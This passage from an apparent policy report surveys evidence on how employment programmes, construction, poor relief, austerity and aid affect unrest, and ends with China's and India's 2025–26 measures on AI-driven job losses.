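The best-known experiment with men likely to fight took place in Liberia after its civil wars. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) studied more than 1,000 men, many of them former fighters, who made a living from illegal mining or from tapping rubber on occupied plantations. A lottery decided who could join a programme that provided farm training, counselling, tools and seeds.

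About a year after the programme ended, the men who had taken part farmed more, earned about $12 a month more and spent roughly a fifth fewer hours on illegal work, though most did not give it up completely. When war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire and recruiters were looking for mercenaries, the participants showed less interest in joining.

In a programme for former fighters in Liberia, supply problems kept some men from receiving all their tools and seeds, so the programme promised them cash later. Those men cut back most on illegal and mercenary activity, presumably because they would have lost the money by leaving. Training without tools or cash seemed to do little. This result deserves more attention than it usually gets because retraining is the most common official response to AI, although former fighters in Liberia have little in common with office workers in Manila.

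A programme that raises incomes does not necessarily win support for the government. Uganda gave groups of young people, chosen by lottery, grants of nearly $400 per person to start trades. Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala found that the grants raised earnings but also made recipients more likely to campaign and vote for the opposition. The researchers suggest that people with their own income depend less on favours from the ruling party and feel freer to oppose it. This may not be bad for a country's stability, because the recipients expressed their discontent in elections.

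### Construction as a buffer in Chinese cities

Chinese cities have used construction to replace some lost factory jobs. *Building Through Downturns* (Qiu, 2026) examines 281 cities during the export slowdown of 2013–16, which also increased strikes. For each additional standard deviation fall in exports, the share of working-age people in manufacturing fell by 0.66 percentage points, and the share in construction rose by about 0.05 points the following year. Construction was the only sector to grow, but it replaced just 8 or 9 per cent of the lost factory jobs, according to two calculations in the draft.

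City governments can expand construction quickly because they control the supply of urban land. They sell plots to developers, who hire builders, and spend the proceeds on roads, bridges and public housing. Construction grew more in cities with younger party secretaries and in those with larger increases in labour unrest, so officials seem to have used it partly to prevent unrest. Qiu does not show that the extra jobs reduced strikes.

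Qiu did the same analysis for industrial robots, in one of the few studies of how governments respond to automation itself. Cities more exposed to robots lost manufacturing jobs and gained construction jobs a year later. Qiu's estimates imply that the gain was about 7 per cent of the loss. Robots did not slow these cities' growth, so officials were probably responding to the lost jobs rather than to a weak economy.

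After 2020 the central government restricted borrowing by property developers, and many could not finish flats they had already sold. Buyers in dozens of cities refused to pay their mortgages or threatened to stop. These protests were more likely in cities that had earlier lost more exports and sold more land. Qiu cautions that the export losses may have led to the protests in other ways. If land sales were the link, the sales that helped some cities avoid unrest among workers later contributed to the homebuyers' protests.

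Few other governments could copy this, because in most emerging economies private owners hold much of the urban land. Construction also employs mostly men, while automation in garment factories or call centres would displace many women.

### Relief and what happens when governments withdraw it

From 1601, England taxed property owners in every parish to support the poor. Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun, in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (2013), compared English counties over a long period before 1834 and found less unrest where relief was more generous. They argue that relief also helped industrialisation, because people who could count on support had less reason to resist new methods. Caprettini and Voth similarly found that poor relief weakened the link between threshing machines and riots. Both results are correlations, however, and parishes that could afford generous relief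 may have been calmer for other reasons.

The British Parliament cut poor relief sharply in 1834, and some counties lost much more than others. Eric Melander and Martina Miotto found that crime rose where relief fell most. The increase was mainly in property crime such as theft, and it was larger in the months when farms had little work. In the late 1830s, protesters in northern England attacked officials who tried to introduce the new relief system. Opposition to the system also brought many people into Chartism, but the government survived the unrest.

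In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied the effect of spending cuts in European countries from 1919 to 2008. They counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions, and found more of them in years when governments cut spending. Recessions did not explain the pattern, and tax rises had a much weaker effect. Democracies and autocracies reacted similarly, but cuts led to less unrest where courts or parliaments limited the government's power.

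The counts come from newspapers, and governments may cut spending when people are already angry. The results also describe Europe, but similar events have occurred in emerging economies. Indonesia raised fuel prices on 4 May 1998 under an agreement with the IMF, and President Suharto resigned on 21 May, after riots, student protests and the loss of his allies' support. Tax rises can also lead to protests. In June 2024 Kenyan protesters stormed parliament over a tax bill. President William Ruto withdrew it, dismissed most of the cabinet and stayed in office.

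A government takes a risk when it introduces relief that it cannot keep paying for. People come to expect a benefit, and losing it may anger them more than never having had it, as happened with the oil workers of Daqing and their heating allowance.

### Aid that armed groups can seize

Relief can also increase violence, because food aid and development money can attract armed groups, much as oil did in Colombia. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian argued in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2014) that American wheat shipments made civil wars more common and longer. They used the size of the American wheat harvest as an instrument for food aid, because the government sends more wheat abroad after a good year. Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett later objected that wheat harvests and civil wars had followed similar long-run trends by coincidence, which could produce the result even if food aid had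 no effect.

Evidence from the Philippines is stronger, and it suggests that the form of the aid matters. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied two programmes there. The first paid for roads, schools and other village projects in the poorest municipalities. They compared municipalities just poor enough to qualify with those that narrowly missed out. Conflict casualties rose in the ones that qualified, mostly while officials were preparing the projects. The researchers think insurgents attacked to stop a programme that would have made the government more popular.

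The second programme paid cash directly to poor mothers whose children attended school and health clinics. In a randomised experiment, conflict fell in the villages that received the money. Insurgents can attack a road crew or a public meeting much more easily than intercept many small payments to families. A government that expects violence after job losses would probably do better to pay people directly than to announce a large project in a contested area.

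### Why poorer countries can do less

Most displaced workers in emerging economies get no unemployment insurance. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that only about one unemployed person in six worldwide received an unemployment benefit, and in the poorest countries almost none did.

Lack of money is only part of the problem. Suppose a country has 10 million workers, 8 million of them informal, and its government collects $3.9 billion a year, or 13 per cent of national income. If automation displaces 200,000 people, paying each of them $60 a month for a year would cost $144 million. That is 3.7 per cent of government revenue, which is expensive but possible.

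The government doesn't know which informal workers lost factory jobs. A dismissed machinist who now sells fruit looks the same to an official as the woman at the next stall, who has sold fruit for ten years. Paying all 8 million informal workers instead would cost $5.76 billion, more than the government's entire revenue. People who would have gotten factory jobs if not for automation are even harder to identify.

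Public works programmes don't have to identify who is poor, because only people who need the money will dig ponds for the minimum wage. During the Covid pandemic, Togo paid informal workers through their mobile phones. Researchers helped choose some of the recipients with software that estimated poverty from satellite images and phone records. This method missed fewer poor people than choosing whole districts would have. Call-centre and software workers are easier to reach because their employers already have payroll records.

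Automation may also move taxable income abroad, because the companies that sell the software pay most of their tax elsewhere. The World Bank notes that a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced AI models, the chips and the data centres. Georgieva warns that AI could erode the tax base and that heavily indebted governments will face hard choices about helping the most vulnerable. She advises them not to let their tax systems strongly favour or discourage automation.

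A government could tax foreign digital companies directly, but it may face retaliation. From 2016, India charged a 6 per cent levy on online advertising sold by foreign firms. It abolished the levy in April 2025, during trade negotiations with the United States.

### What China and India are doing about AI and jobs

China is encouraging firms to adopt AI quickly while trying to prevent mass layoffs. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" policy calls for faster adoption in almost every industry over the following decade. In June 2026 the council issued a five-year employment plan. Huang's *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* describes it as the latest in a flurry of measures. The plan links employment to the country's long-term stability and sets avoiding large-scale unemployment as its bottom line.

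China issued guidelines on AI and employment on 23 October, two weeks after a vice minister promised action (*China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances*, 2026). The guidelines list 18 tasks, including a system for assessing risks to employment and early warnings of job losses (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Officials should favour AI in dangerous work and in industries short of labour, and manage its "scope, pace, and intensity" in industries that employ many people (Yicai Global, *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026). The guidelines also encourage firms to warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale.

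Courts and arbitrators have gone further than the guidelines in individual cases. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a man surnamed Zhou who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month until other models took over his work. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and when he refused, it dismissed him with 311,695 yuan in compensation. Chinese law lets a firm end a contract if a "major change" in circumstances makes it impossible to perform. The court decided that the firm's use of AI was not such a change, that a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable offer, and that the dismissal was unlawful. Fortune (2026) reports the court's view that firms cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because technology has improved. A Beijing arbitration panel had ruled similarly in the case of a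 map data collector, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk on to its staff.

OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) says legal scholars found the Hangzhou ruling reassuring. But Chinese courts publish model cases as guidance, which other judges do not have to follow. The usual remedy for an unlawful dismissal is higher compensation, so the ruling makes replacing workers more expensive without preventing it. Chinese labour law also allows a firm that introduces a major technical innovation to dismiss 20 or more people if it first tries to change their contracts, consults its staff and reports to the labour authorities. Firms can still decline to renew a contract or leave a vacancy unfilled.

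India has no comparable policy on dismissals caused by AI. Under four labour codes that took effect in November 2025, factories, mines and plantations need government permission for layoffs only if they have at least 300 workers, up from 100. The codes also require employers to pay 15 days' wages into a retraining fund for each worker they lay off, and require delivery and ride-hailing platforms to contribute to social security for the people who work through them.

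In October 2025 NITI Aayog, a government think tank, estimated that employment in India's technology services could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. It thought India could instead gain up to 4 million jobs by training enough people, and it proposed a national programme to train them. In February 2026 the finance minister announced a committee whose work includes studying AI's effect on jobs.

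| Measure | Status | What is known about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| China's employment plan for 2026–30 | Government plan | Too early to measure |
| China's guidelines on AI and employment | Official guidance, not a statute | Too early to measure |
| Hangzhou and Beijing rulings | Decisions under existing law | The outcome of two cases, but not whether firms now dismiss fewer people |
| India's labour codes | Law in force since November 2025 | Too early to judge the effect on layoffs or unrest |
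| NITI Aayog's training programme | Proposal | Forecasts only |
| India's new rural employment guarantee | Law passed in December 2025 | Studies cover only the old scheme |
| India's hiring subsidy | Budgeted programme, August 2025 to July 2027 | A target of 35 million jobs, which is not an estimate of its effect |

The new rural guarantee raises the limit from 100 to 125 days of work a year but makes most states pay 40 per cent of the cost. It also lets them suspend the work for up to 60 days in the busy farming season. Poor states may struggle to pay their share, and under the old scheme violence fell mostly in states that ran it well.

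The hiring subsidy addresses jobs that automation might prevent from being created. It pays new formal workers up to 15,000 rupees and gives employers up to 3,000 rupees a month for each extra person they hire. It ends after two years in most industries and after four in manufacturing. Some employers will collect the money for people they would have hired anyway. The subsidy may also do little in offices where software costs less than the part of the wage the employer still has to pay.
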